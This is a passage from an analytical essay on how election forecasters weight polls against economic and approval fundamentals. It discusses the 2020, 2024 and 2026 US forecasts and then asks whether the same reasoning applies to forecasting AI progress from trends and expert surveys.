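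Gelman and colleagues also acknowledge that the model uses current economic and approval figures without allowing for how they might change by November. The error assigned to the fundamentals should therefore be larger in summer than in autumn. In the example, if that error is set at 5 points with 120 days to go, the weight on fundamentals is 41% instead of 52%, and it falls much less over the rest of the campaign.

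*Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (Han, Gelman and Vehtari, 2025) tested some of these assumptions on data from 2016, when the fundamentals pointed to a tight race and the polls to a clear Clinton lead. In the forecast for fourteen days before the election, changing the assumed average polling bias from zero to roughly one point shifted a substantial number of electoral votes. The researchers conclude that a headline such as an 80% chance of victory can depend heavily on the assumption of zero average bias. They also examined the correlations between states, which the forecasters calculate by giving demographic similarity a weight of three quarters and a uniform national swing a weight of one quarter. These weights affect how the forecast changes from state to state when polls and fundamentals conflict, and nobody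 had systematically validated them.

### When polls become informative

The decline in the table depends on an assumed rate of drift, which can be checked against historical polls. In *The Timeline of Presidential Elections*, Erikson and Wlezien (2012) collected nearly 2,000 national polls covering every US presidential election from 1952 to 2008. Polls from the start of the election year had almost no predictive power. By mid-April, once pollsters were asking voters to choose between the likely candidates, preferences had become clear.

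The political scientist John Sides describes a graph from the same research that shows how much of the variation in election results the polls could account for on each day. Polls taken 300 days before the election accounted for almost none of it. The share rose sharply over the next three months or so, during the primaries, and even more sharply in the last three months of the campaign. RealClearPolling's *Do Early Polls Accurately Predict Election Results* reports that, by Wlezien's count, the candidate ahead in early summer, a few weeks before the party conventions, lost five of the 18 elections since 1952.

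A constant rate of drift can't reproduce this pattern. At 300 days, the formula in the example would still give the polls about a third of the weight, although the historical evidence supports giving them almost none. One solution is to ignore the earliest polls. The data that Han and colleagues describe for the Economist model start around March.

Polls elsewhere suggest that the example's drift may be too slow. Jennings and Wlezien (2015) analysed more than 26,000 polls from 45 countries in *The Timeline of Elections*. Two hundred days before an election, predictions based on the polls had a typical error of 6 points for presidential elections and 4 points for parliamentary ones. By election day, the errors were practically the same. For the error to be 2.5 points on election day and 6 points 200 days earlier, the drift variance would have to be about 0.15 a day, and the weight on fundamentals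 at 120 days would be 60%. Recent US polls have been steady, which supports a lower figure, so a forecaster has to decide whether older and foreign campaigns are relevant.

In a 2016 presentation also titled *The Timeline of Presidential Elections*, Wlezien concludes that conventions have large effects, debates have little or none, and campaigns mostly "deliver" the fundamentals as voters gradually return to their usual party or reach a verdict on the president. This helps explain why polls improve, and it supports the backward random walk, in which the fundamentals describe where opinion will end up, over a forward one, in which opinion could end up anywhere.

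### Starting from the polls instead

Nate Silver's model, which ran at FiveThirtyEight and now appears in the newsletter Silver Bulletin, relies mainly on polls. It uses fundamentals to steady the forecast early on and phases them out as the election approaches. The fundamentals are an economic index, incumbency and the previous popular-vote margin. Silver also adjusts the polls for known temporary effects. According to *2024 presidential election model methodology update* (Silver, 2024), the model assumes that a candidate gains a net of about 2.5 points at the peak of a convention bounce, so it doesn't treat the whole bounce as lasting support.

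A phase-out gives the fundamentals a weight of zero on election day, compared with 28% in the example. By the optimal-weight formula, zero is right in the example only if the errors of the two sources have a correlation of about 0.62. One argument for zero is that the polls already reflect the fundamentals by then, because voters have reacted to the economy. This is largely true, but it is no reason to expect a correlation that high. If the polls reach the wrong people, the fundamentals can still indicate which way the polls are likely to be wrong.

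A better argument for phasing out fundamentals models is that they may be much less accurate than they seem. In the example, dropping the fundamentals on election day raises the typical error from 2.1 points to 2.5. But giving them 28% of the weight is more accurate than using the polls alone only if the fundamentals' true error is below about 6.2 points. Phasing them out gives up a modest expected gain to avoid relying on a regression that may be badly wrong.

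Other forecasters estimate the weights from past elections. Lock and Gelman (2010) combined several sources based on their errors in earlier elections. In *A Dynamic Forecast*, Lindsay and Allen (2024) regressed state results on the previous election's result and on polls from the same point in earlier campaigns. As they updated the model, its coefficients gave more weight to the polls. This approach needs no assumption about drift, but forecasters have to estimate new coefficients for each date from the same few elections.

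### Which fundamentals to use

Forecasters disagree about what belongs among the fundamentals, especially about whether to include the presidential approval rating. Wlezien treats approval as a summary of the economy, national security and the tendency of parties to lose support the longer they govern, so it can capture things that no economic series measures. Enns and Colner (2024), in *Understanding Biden's Exit and the 2024 Election*, base their forecast on presidential approval and the economy in each state, whereas Silver's regression leaves approval out.

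Presidential approval ratings also come from surveys. If one party's supporters are more willing to answer pollsters, surveys will overstate both the approval of that party's president and the vote for its candidate, so the errors in the fundamentals and the polls will be correlated. With a correlation of 0.3, the best election-day weight for the fundamentals in the example drops from 28% to 20%. Treating the errors as independent would count part of the same polling error twice.

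Wlezien finds that voters respond more to the direction of the economy than to its level. One of his measures sums growth in income per person over the presidential term, giving each quarter 1.25 times the weight of the one before, so the final year receives about 60% of the total weight. *Forecasting the 2020 Presidential Election* (2020), by Erikson and Wlezien, instead uses an index of leading indicators because it helps predict economic changes still to come before the vote.

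Silver's index has six economic variables and The Economist's had eight. An index makes a forecast less sensitive to one odd series, such as a jump in incomes caused by a one-off government payment. It also needs only one coefficient, while eight separate series would need eight. However, an index can hide choices about what goes into it. In a comparison of models of the 2024 election, Reuning and Dooley (2024) complain that forecasters often disclose only that they have created an "economic index", and find it unclear how much the different measures matter. They consider The Economist's approach more principled.

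Political polarisation weakens the link between the economy and the vote, because committed partisans vote for their party however the economy is doing. The Economist's 2020 regression accounts for this by multiplying economic growth by the share of swing voters. For example, if a strong economy is worth 3 points to the incumbent when 20% of voters are open to switching, it is worth 1.5 points when only 10% are. Silver similarly adjusts the effects of both the economy and incumbency, using a measure of polarisation from congressional voting records. For 2024, Gelman, Goodrich and Han revised The Economist's fundamentals again to reflect the economy's declining importance.

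Polarisation affects the weights in a second way, because polls are steadier when voters don't change their minds. If the drift variance in the example fell to 0.03 a day, the weight on fundamentals at 120 days would be 38% instead of 52%. None of this makes the winner easier to predict. Gelman and colleagues point out that polarised elections are more predictable in vote share but also closer. If a forecast has a typical error of 2 points, a candidate forecast to get 55% has a 99% chance of winning the popular vote, and one forecast to get 51% has a 69% chance.

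### Overfitting and how to detect it

With so few elections, it is easy to find variables that fit past results but have nothing to do with voting. Mind Matters (2020) gives a deliberately absurd example, a regression that uses nine weather variables to predict the ten presidential elections from 1980 to 2016. The fit is perfect because nine coefficients and a constant can match any ten results. Applied to 1940, the same equation predicts minus 11% of the vote for Franklin Roosevelt, who won 55%.

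Milder overfitting is harder to spot, and it distorts the weights as well as the forecast. Suppose three variables predict the vote with an unavoidable error of 3 points, and a forecaster has data from eighteen elections. The table compares an ordinary regression on those three variables with one that adds five irrelevant variables, assuming normally distributed data. The weights are for election day and assume a polling error of 2.5 points.

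| Variables | Typical error on the elections used for fitting | Typical error on a new election | Weight based on the fitted error | Weight based on the true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 47% | 35% |
| 8 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 58% | 25% |

Adding useless variables to a fundamentals regression makes it fit past elections better but predict new ones less accurately. A forecaster who weights the regression by its fit would therefore give it more weight when it deserves less.

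The Economist's forecasters guarded against this by using elastic net regression, which penalises large coefficients and can shrink unhelpful ones to zero. They also used leave-one-out testing, in which they removed one election, fitted the regression to the others, predicted the missing result and repeated this for every election. The 2.6-point error comes from this test, so it is more trustworthy than an error measured on the elections used for fitting.

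But leave-one-out testing uses later elections to predict earlier ones, which no real forecaster can do. It also can't correct for choices people made after seeing all the results. Someone who tries fifty combinations of variables and keeps the one with the smallest test error has fitted the model to the test as well. Checking the complete model is harder because it requires old polls as well as old results, and Heidemanns and colleagues relied mainly on 2008, 2012 and 2016. Gelman and colleagues note that ten past elections do not provide 500 independent state results, because the states' errors are correlated. Even if ten events were independent and each had a forecast probability of 70%, anywhere from five to nine of them could happen without giving good reason to doubt the forecasts.

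## Disputes over the weights in unusual elections

Forecasters base their weights on past elections, so the weights are most open to dispute when the current election looks unlike those. Forecasters had reason to argue about the weights in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections and the 2026 midterms.

### 2020: an economy outside the range of the data

US output fell at an annual rate of about 31% in the second quarter of 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, and grew at an annual rate of about 33% in the third, as they reopened. The worst second quarter of any earlier postwar election year was in 1980, when output fell at an annual rate of about 8%. No past election could show how voters would respond to changes as large as those of 2020.

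The problem was worst for the "time for change" model of the political scientist Alan Abramowitz. It predicts the vote for the president's party from second-quarter growth, the president's approval rating and whether the party has held the White House for only one term. Each point of annualised growth adds about half a point to the predicted vote. If Donald Trump could otherwise expect half the vote, the second-quarter figure would have cut the prediction to about a third, and the third-quarter figure would have raised it to about two thirds. For 2020, Abramowitz dropped economic growth and relied on Trump's approval rating.

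The Economist and FiveThirtyEight kept the economy in their forecasts but measured it with indexes instead of a single growth figure. In Silver's index at FiveThirtyEight, the collapse in employment was partly offset by household incomes, which government payments had raised. Silver also made the forecast less certain because of economic volatility and an unusual volume of major news.

The state approval-and-economy model combines presidential approval with economic conditions in each state and gives later months more weight. Conditions were changing so fast that the forecast depended heavily on how much extra weight those months received. The model's builders therefore repeated the calculation with seven different weightings and pooled the simulations.

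An ordinary regression already contains a partial safeguard, because its typical error grows as the inputs move away from past values:

typical error = s × √(1 + 1/n + d² ÷ S)

Here, s is the typical error around the fitted line, n is the number of past elections, d is the distance of this year's growth from the past average, and S is the sum of the squared distances in past elections. Suppose growth in 18 past elections averaged 3% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and s is 2.6 points. At −31% growth, the forecast's typical error is 6.0 points. If election-day polls are typically wrong by 2.5 points, the best weight on fundamentals falls from 48% to 15%.

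That weight may still be too high, because the formula assumes that the relation stays linear far outside the data. If polls put Trump at 46% and the regression puts him at a third, a 15% weight on the regression lowers the combined forecast by nearly two points. When an input is this extreme, replacing it makes more sense than reducing its weight.

In 2020, Biden won 52.3% of the two-party vote. FiveThirtyEight's final forecast gave him an 89% chance of winning and The Economist's gave him 97%, and both expected a vote share of about 54%. More than three months before the election, the state approval-and-economy model had predicted 54.5%, with the right winner in every state except Georgia. A large academic survey, which interviewed more than 8,000 people in the eleven weeks before the election, also came out at 54.5%. Any weighted average of the model and the survey would have been 54.5%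 too, so changing the weights could not have corrected the error. The economy had caused most of the worry, but the polls were wrong, and approval ratings also come from surveys, which may explain part of the shared error. Fisher (2026), in *US midterms 2026*, notes that polls for the House of Representatives had the same problem that year, giving Democrats a lead of around 7 points when the party won by 3.

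### 2024: polls and fundamentals point to different winners

In July 2024, Biden was behind in the polls and had just performed badly in a debate with Trump. The Economist gave Biden about a 25% chance of re-election and Silver's model gave 28%. 538, as ABC News now called FiveThirtyEight, gave 53%. G. Elliott Morris, who had helped build The Economist's 2020 model, now ran 538 and had replaced Silver's old model there with a new one. Biden's chances in the new model had risen since the debate, although 538's polling average had moved 2 points towards Trump.

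The forecast mattered because Democrats were deciding whether Biden should withdraw. *The only place Biden is winning* (Tani, 2024) reports that Ron Klain, Biden's former chief of staff, shared the forecast to mock people who said Biden had no path to victory.

Silver's *Why I don't buy 538's new election model* objects mainly to the weight 538 put on fundamentals. Nationally, 538 had Trump ahead by 1.9 points in the polls and Biden ahead by 3.3 on fundamentals. Its full forecast had Biden ahead by 2.6, which implies a weight of about 85% on fundamentals. But 538's published range for the fundamentals, from roughly Trump by 20 to Biden by 30, was wider than its range for the polls, so it seemed to give most of the weight to its less reliable source.

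Silver's own model had similar inputs, with Trump ahead by 2.0 in the polls and Biden ahead by 2.5 on fundamentals. It gave polls 70% of the weight and forecast a Trump lead of about 0.6. Almost all of the difference between the two models came from the weights. Silver's weights would have put Trump ahead by 0.3 if applied to 538's inputs.

538's Wisconsin forecast was stranger, because no average of its two inputs could have produced it. 538 expected Trump to lead by 2.7 points in the final polls and Biden to lead by 0.2 based on fundamentals, but it forecast a Biden win by 1.3. A commenter on Gelman's *My comments on Nate Silver's comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast* (2024) suggested that this could happen if a model took the national result mainly from fundamentals and Wisconsin's position relative to the nation mainly from polls. Both components favoured Biden, so their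 sum could be better for him than either source's own forecast for the state.

Silver had a competing product and a long-running quarrel with Morris, and acknowledged both the rivalry and a dislike of Morris. But the objection doesn't depend on trusting Silver, because the numbers are easy to check.

Morris defended the model on social media, but ABC News would not let anyone discuss it on the record with Tani. A source the network approved on condition of anonymity said that 538 gave more credit to incumbency and treated early polls with more scepticism. Polls had historically moved by 7 or 8 points between July and the election, and Biden was only 3 points behind in the decisive states. The source also said that 538 chose this model because it performed best on past elections.

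This is a good argument for a forecast near 50%, but a weaker one for a forecast with Biden ahead. A candidate who trails by 2 points has a 31% chance of winning the popular vote if the typical error of the forecast lead is 4 points, and a 40% chance if it is 8 points. More uncertainty therefore brings the probability closer to 50% even if the fundamentals get no weight. To put Biden ahead, the model also had to make its central forecast more favorable to him than the polls were.

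Gelman attributes the disagreement mainly to how large a swing each model allowed. The two fundamentals forecasts of the lead differed by only 0.8 points. But 538 allowed for swings like that of 1988, when Michael Dukakis lost a large summer lead, while Silver and The Economist assumed that polls would stay as steady as in recent campaigns. Silver argues that 538 overestimated the potential swing by using noisy state polls going back to 1948. Gelman adds that 538, like The Economist, had not set the weight directly.

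Gelman also found the criticism somewhat ironic. In August 2020, Silver's FiveThirtyEight forecast for Florida had a 95% interval 32 points wide, compared with 22 points at The Economist, where Morris then worked. The 538 interval for Pennsylvania that Silver criticised in 2024 was 35 points wide. By then, the two forecasters had changed employers and roughly swapped levels of caution. Gelman conjectures that working for a prominent site may encourage people to be cautious.

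#### What 538 found and changed

Biden withdrew on 21 July, and a month later 538 published a revised model with an explanation of the old one. In the old model's last forecast for Pennsylvania, polls had Trump ahead by 3.9 points and fundamentals had Biden ahead by 1. Given the uncertainty 538 assigned to each, polls should have received about 74% of the weight, for a forecast of Trump by 2.6. The model actually forecast Trump by 0.3, which implies a weight of about 27% on polls, so the weights on polls and fundamentals were almost exactly reversed.

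The fault lay in how 538's model simulated opinion changes between July and November. It drew changes for three parties in 56 jurisdictions jointly, with an average correlation of about 0.8 between states. There was little data about future movement, so the simulated changes ended up matching the fundamentals. 538 maintains that the model was technically working as designed and had produced expected results on past elections, but concedes that it relied on fundamentals more than intended.

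Gelman's explanation, caution about drift, can justify a wide forecast and some weight on fundamentals, but most of the 85% came from a modelling problem. The Pennsylvania calculation already allows for large swings in the polls and still gives fundamentals a weight of only 26%.

In the new version, 538 ran separate forecasts from polls and from fundamentals, with 10,000 simulations each, and mixed them using a weight that depended mainly on the time left until the election.

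| Days before the election | Weight on polls | Weight on fundamentals |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 65% | 35% |
| 69 | 81% | 19% |
| 0 | 98.5% | 1.5% |

This method is a linear pool because it mixes simulations, so agreement between the two sources does not narrow the forecast as it would in a single Bayesian model. 538 accepted that drawback in return for weights it could state and explain.

The 1.5% weight on fundamentals on election day is very low. 538 included the possible error of the final polls in the forecast, but did not lower the polls' weight to account for it. It put the typical error of its fundamentals forecast at 9 points in the lead. If final polls typically miss the lead by 5 points, and the two errors are uncorrelated, the optimal weight on fundamentals is 24%.

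#### The other fundamentals

Giving fundamentals more weight could help or hurt Biden, depending on which ones the forecaster chose, so the argument between Silver and Morris was about more than whether to trust fundamentals. The state approval-and-economy model, which counted Biden's low approval ratings heavily, gave him less than a one-in-ten chance of winning. After Kamala Harris replaced him, it gave Trump a 73% chance, with 50.3% of the two-party vote. 538, by contrast, gave a large bonus for incumbency.

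Trump beat Harris with about 50.8% of the two-party vote and 312 electoral votes, the same total the state model gave him if he won every state leaning towards him. By then, both 538 and Silver rated the race almost exactly even. Biden was no longer a candidate, so the election could not show whose forecast for him had been right.

### 2026: the same polls and different odds

FiveThirtyEight had closed by 2026. *A field guide to 2026 election forecasts* (Rakich, 2026) describes a larger field of sites whose methods and results differed. Morris had started one of them, FiftyPlusOne.

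Forecasts of Congress depend less on polls than presidential forecasts do. Many House districts have little or no independent polling, and Silver Bulletin notes that non-polling evidence is richer because each midterm has around 500 races. The Silver and FiftyPlusOne models both combined polls, fundamentals and experts' ratings of individual races.

Democrats won both chambers. The table shows the final probabilities that forecasters and two prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, gave that result, with the Brier scores that Morris (2026) reported in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*.

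| Forecaster or market | House probability | House Brier score | Senate probability | Senate Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 0.0003 | 79% | 0.043 |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 0.0016 | 82% | 0.032 |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 0.003 | 76% | 0.056 |
| Kalshi | 94% | 0.004 | 75.5% | 0.060 |
| The Economist | about 93% | 0.005 | about 50% | 0.13–0.23 |
| VoteHub | 89% | 0.012 | 52–64% | 0.13–0.23 |
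| Decision Desk HQ | 84% | 0.026 | 52–64% | 0.13–0.23 |

For the last two rows, the Senate probabilities are inferred from the range of Brier scores.

For a single event, the Brier score ranks forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened. Anyone who had declared a Democratic House certain, including many partisans, would have scored better than everyone in the table.

Polls were hardly necessary to forecast the House. Fisher points out that Democrats had won it in every midterm under a Republican president since 1954 except 2002, or nine times out of ten. A forecaster who knew only that could have given them a 90% chance and scored 0.01, better than VoteHub and Decision Desk HQ. Some of those nine victories came during a long period when Democrats won the House regardless of who was president, so the base rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, polls and history both favored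 the Democrats, so we can't tell from the result how much weight either deserved.

The Senate was a harder test because control depended on the polls' shared error. Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026) quotes Morris's estimate that Democrats would win 54 seats if polls erred as they had in the previous two midterms, but only 50, one short of the 51 they needed, if polls erred as they had in recent presidential elections. In *The final polls and race ratings show a late shift toward Democrats*, Morris and Marriner (2026) explain that an error like those of 2020 or 2024 could erase the small Democratic leads in four Republican-held states. A forecaster's Senate probability therefore depended largely on which past polling errors the forecaster considered relevant.

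Experts who rate races by judgment had been slow to foresee the Democratic victory. In September, Morris argued in *The race raters are lowballing the Democrats* (2026) that three leading groups were underestimating the party's chance of winning the House by about 30 percentage points. The groups rated between 200 and 210 seats as at least leaning Democratic, and adding every toss-up would not have brought any group's total above 233. According to Morris's post-election count, Democrats won or were on course to win 255 to 260 seats.

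The statistical forecasts were also too low, though by less. FiftyPlusOne's *Election forecast* (2026), published on 3 August, gave Democrats an 85% chance of winning the House, with a median of 230 seats and a range from 211 to 253. It correctly favored Democrats, but they won more seats than the top of that range.

#### Scoring individual races

Comparisons across many races are more informative than two results for control of Congress. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis in which markets did no better than forecasts for most of the campaign but beat them near election day, when forecasts and polls had become stale. Morris (2026) reports in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* that FiftyPlusOne had the best overall score in that analysis, and that markets overtook it on individual races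 in the final days.

Superforecasters did well too. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports average Brier scores of 0.086 for its superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket on 16 races, assuming that the Democrat won in Alaska, where counting continued. If the Republican won there, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. But the lead depends heavily on Iowa, where superforecasters gave the winning Democrat a 52% chance and Polymarket gave 43%. If that candidate had lost, the gap of 0.015 would have shrunk to about 0.004. Because superforecasters considered the Iowa race nearly even, their lead is weak evidence that they forecast better than the market.

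#### Forecasts with and without polls

*ElectIt*, an academic forecast by Ebanks, Katz and King, had the best design for measuring what polls add. It describes three versions of the same model. The first uses past results, incumbency, candidates' records and the usual midterm losses of the president's party, but no campaign polls. The second adds national polls that ask which party people will support for the House, and the third also adds district and state polls. Scoring all three on the same races would show how much each set of polls contributes.

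Ebanks (2026), in *How to Prompt an Election Forecast from Scratch*, recalls a forecast on 2 October that gave Democrats an 87% chance of winning the House. The publicised forecast later gave Republicans a 5% chance, leaving about 95% for Democrats. Both the addition of polls and the passage of time may have contributed to this eight-point rise, so it does not measure the effect of polls alone. The difference in Brier scores is small, 0.017 against 0.0025. Ebanks and colleagues promised an evaluation after all the races were decided. Its most useful result would be a comparison of the versions in races where polls and the model disagreed.

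The version with all polls also forecast too few Democratic seats in the House. In the scenario where the polls were almost exactly right, its median forecast was 239 seats, and by Morris's count the party won at least 16 more.

### How much one result reveals about a weight

*Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) raises an obvious complaint about election forecasts, that it is hard to see how they could be wrong if the forecaster is judged right whatever happens. Admirers praised Silver for favouring the winners in 2008 and 2012, and praised him again in 2016 for giving Trump a substantial chance while favouring Clinton.

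A single result can count against a forecast, but usually only a little. How much depends on the probabilities that two forecasters gave to what happened. FiftyPlusOne gave a Democratic House 98% and Decision Desk HQ gave it 84%, a ratio of 1.17. Someone who had thought the two models equally likely to be right should now favour FiftyPlusOne by 54% to 46%. For the Senate, Silver Bulletin's 82% against The Economist's 50% moves even odds further, to 62% against 38%, but that is still too little to settle an argument about method.

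Repeated forecasts of one event add less evidence of accuracy than they seem to. Morris reports that FiftyPlusOne beat Kalshi on control of Congress on all 95 days from August to the election. FiftyPlusOne gave Democrats a higher chance of winning each chamber throughout that period, so the same two results decided all 95 comparisons. If Democrats had lost the Senate, the same forecasts would have lost to Kalshi on all 95 days.

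The vote share provides more information about a forecast's accuracy than the winner does. In 2020 The Economist's 97% chance of a Biden win earned a better Brier score than FiveThirtyEight's 89%, although its forecast of the vote was no closer. But even with vote shares, it takes many elections to tell which weight is better. Suppose polls and fundamentals are 4 points apart in every election, and two forecasters give fundamentals 30% and 70% of the weight. Their forecasts differ by 1.6 points. If one of them is right on average, with a typical error of 2.5 points, each election shifts the odds in that forecaster's favour by a factor of about 1.23. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 15 presidential elections, or sixty years. If polls and fundamentals were only 1 point apart, it would take more than 200 elections.

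Forecasters can learn much faster by checking whether a model works as intended. The best evidence against 538's July weights was available before anyone voted. The model's Wisconsin forecast lay outside the range of its two inputs, and the Pennsylvania calculation showed that the model wasn't following the uncertainties it had been given. It would still have had that fault if Biden had stayed in the race and won. Silver warned that such a win might validate an unsound model on a "sample size of one election".

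### Rules fixed in advance and changes made afterwards

Silver's phase-out of fundamentals and 538's revised model both change the weights during a campaign according to a rule set in advance. Because 538 had published its rule, readers could estimate the October weight before seeing the October polls.

538's adoption of that rule was different because it came before the election, so 538 could not choose the rule to fit the result. But 538 had already seen the polls, the old model's forecast and the reaction to it. It then ran the new model on every day of the campaign so far and reported that the model "moved appropriately in response to new polls". Critics had by then made clear which movements they considered appropriate, so passing this check was weak evidence for the new model. The mismatch in Pennsylvania was a much better reason for the revision, because it would have been a fault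 whichever candidate it helped.

That suggests testing any change made midway by asking whether the forecaster would still have made it if it had moved the forecast in the other direction. Abramowitz's decision to drop growth in 2020 passes fairly easily, because growth that year was far outside past experience. A forecaster who cuts the weight on fundamentals only because the answer looks wrong is adding a personal opinion to the model without recording it. The opinion may be correct, but it would be better to state it and give it its own weight.

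When Harris replaced Biden, the forecasters who built the state approval-and-economy model had to decide whether to adjust Biden's approval rating for Harris's greater popularity. They agreed to do so only if the same adjustment improved their forecasts for 1988 and 2000, when sitting vice-presidents had run. It reduced the number of states they got wrong from eight to seven in 1988 and from ten to six in 2000, so they used it. Two elections are very little evidence, but the rule did not depend on which candidate the adjustment helped in 2024.

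Replying to a reader's question before Biden withdrew, Gelman had suggested another way to handle a new candidate, by keeping the old polls but adding an error term for the unknown effect of the change. The added error automatically shifts weight from the polls to the fundamentals. In the earlier illustrative model, fundamentals have 50% of the weight 107 days before the election, when Biden withdrew. If the change of candidate adds an independent error of 2 points to the old polls, the fundamentals' weight rises to 55%. The forecaster still has to judge the size of the error, but can do so without considering which candidate benefits.

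Scoring rules should also be set before the results are known. Morris's 2026 scorecard used six measures, on which FiftyPlusOne came second overall, and Good Judgment compared its forecasters with one market on 16 races. Both organisations reported some unfavourable details, but they published their comparisons after knowing the results and did well in them. Fisher instead set benchmarks on election day before the count, including 54% of the two-party vote and about 235 House seats for Democrats.

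No rule can cover every surprise, and a forecaster who finds a serious fault should correct it. The forecaster can keep running the old version alongside the new one so that both build a track record. 538 instead replaced its model after Biden withdrew, so nobody could compare the two sets of weights over the rest of the campaign.

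## Where the comparison between elections and AI holds and where it fails

An AI forecaster who wants to treat trends as fundamentals and experts as polls has to accept four premises:

1. Trends and experts carry different information.
2. Their errors are at least partly independent.
3. Forecasters can measure how large past errors were.
4. Expert judgment becomes more accurate as the outcome approaches, as polls do.

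Premise 4 matters only for changing the weights over time, so a forecaster who rejects it could still use a fixed weight.

### Experts do not decide what AI can do

An election poll samples the people who determine the result, so a larger sample usually gives a better forecast. A larger survey of AI researchers only gives a better estimate of what researchers think. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, nearly four times as many as in their 2022 survey. The larger sample made the estimate of the average opinion more precise, but they point out that individual predictions had not converged. Even if they surveyed every AI researcher, eliminating sampling error, the average prediction could still be wrong by decades.

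The closer counterpart of an AI expert is an analyst who rates congressional races by judgment, since both predict something they don't control.

Staff at AI laboratories are a partial exception. They see systems before release, and their managers set the budgets for training new ones. When a laboratory's leaders say they will use ten times as much compute next year, they are stating an intention, much as a voter does. Their statement is good evidence about training compute but weaker evidence about the resulting model's capabilities, which they can't decide.

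Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Insiders may have done better because they know more, or because progress was fast over those months, which would make habitual optimists look accurate. Company leaders also have a reason to be optimistic, since they have products to sell. Experts probably do have information that the charts lack, especially about unpublished work, but a forecaster would need a longer record to tell whether insiders' accuracy came from that information or from optimism.

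### Experts read the same charts

Voters react to the economy, but they don't adjust their voting intention to match a regression, whereas AI forecasters do something close to that. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which 421 people predicted benchmark scores, revenues and other outcomes for the end of 2025. Many of those who explained their revenue forecasts seemed to be extending growth of two to three times a year. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion for the leading laboratories' combined annualised revenue, which relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024. By December the figure was about $6.4 billion. Tripling the old figure gives $14.1 billion, and tripling the newer one gives $19.2 billion. Anyone who tripled the old figure, whether by judgment or with a formula, would therefore have forecast about $5 billion too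 little even if they were right about growth.

AI forecasts depend on time horizons in a similar way. A commenter on *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* remarks on how much forecasters all focus on METR's measurements, which are the best available for extrapolation but are only one data set. If METR's tasks are unrepresentative, the trend line and many of the experts will be wrong in the same direction.

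A METR pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), asked experts and superforecasters how hypothetical test results would change their forecasts. Both groups would have changed their forecasts if AI systems beat human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The same result on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine learning problems, would have changed their forecasts little because many already expected it by 2027. Their forecasts therefore depended on the results they expected to see as well as those already published.

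Model-based and judgment-based forecasts of AI can overlap. Epoch AI's review of timeline forecasts lists Cotra's biological anchors among the models, with a median of 2052, and Cotra's personal forecast among the judgments, with a median of 2040. But the personal forecast comes from the same model with revised inputs.

The errors can still differ. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Something besides the charts must be affecting their answers, and the right weight for the trend depends on how much. Suppose the trend and an expert's other evidence are independent and equally accurate, so each deserves 50% of the weight. If the expert's answer already gives the trend 25%, the forecaster should give the trend 33% of the combined forecast and the expert's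 answer 67%. If the expert's answer already gives the trend 50%, the forecaster should add no further weight. A survey could measure how much experts rely on the trend by showing the chart to a random half of the panel.

Grace and colleagues collected some indirect evidence of how researchers think by asking them how far their own areas of AI had come towards human-level performance since they began working in them. If an area had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, it would need another twenty at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years that researchers gave when asked directly when machines would be able to do every task. But their answer for every occupation was 93 years, which can't be explained by researchers looking at the same chart.

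### Two questions with dates decades apart

Question wording can bias an expert survey, much as a polling firm's consistent lean, or "house effect", biases its polls. The survey of AI authors contains an extreme case of bias from wording.

Some respondents were asked when unaided machines would be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others were asked when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random and included both in all three surveys. The years are those by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance of reaching each milestone.

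| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The forecast dates for automating all tasks and all occupations should be close. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do nearly every job. In both questions, respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so the wording doesn't fit Sarma and colleagues' suggestion that slow adoption partly explains the gap.

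Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. The question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but the question about occupations didn't. Also, only the people asked about all occupations had first considered four of them: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that some respondents may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have included adoption despite being told not to. They count such framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts.

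The gap between tasks and occupations also appears in the individual answers from 2023, so it isn't a product of the statistics. Adamczewski (2024) went back to those answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Among people asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. Among people asked for the chance within 20 years, the median answer was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

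Ordinary survey noise is a smaller problem than wording that pushes everyone towards later dates. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) notes that about a quarter of respondents change their answer when researchers ask the same question twice. If those changes go in both directions, they mostly cancel out in a large sample, but the effect of the wording remains.

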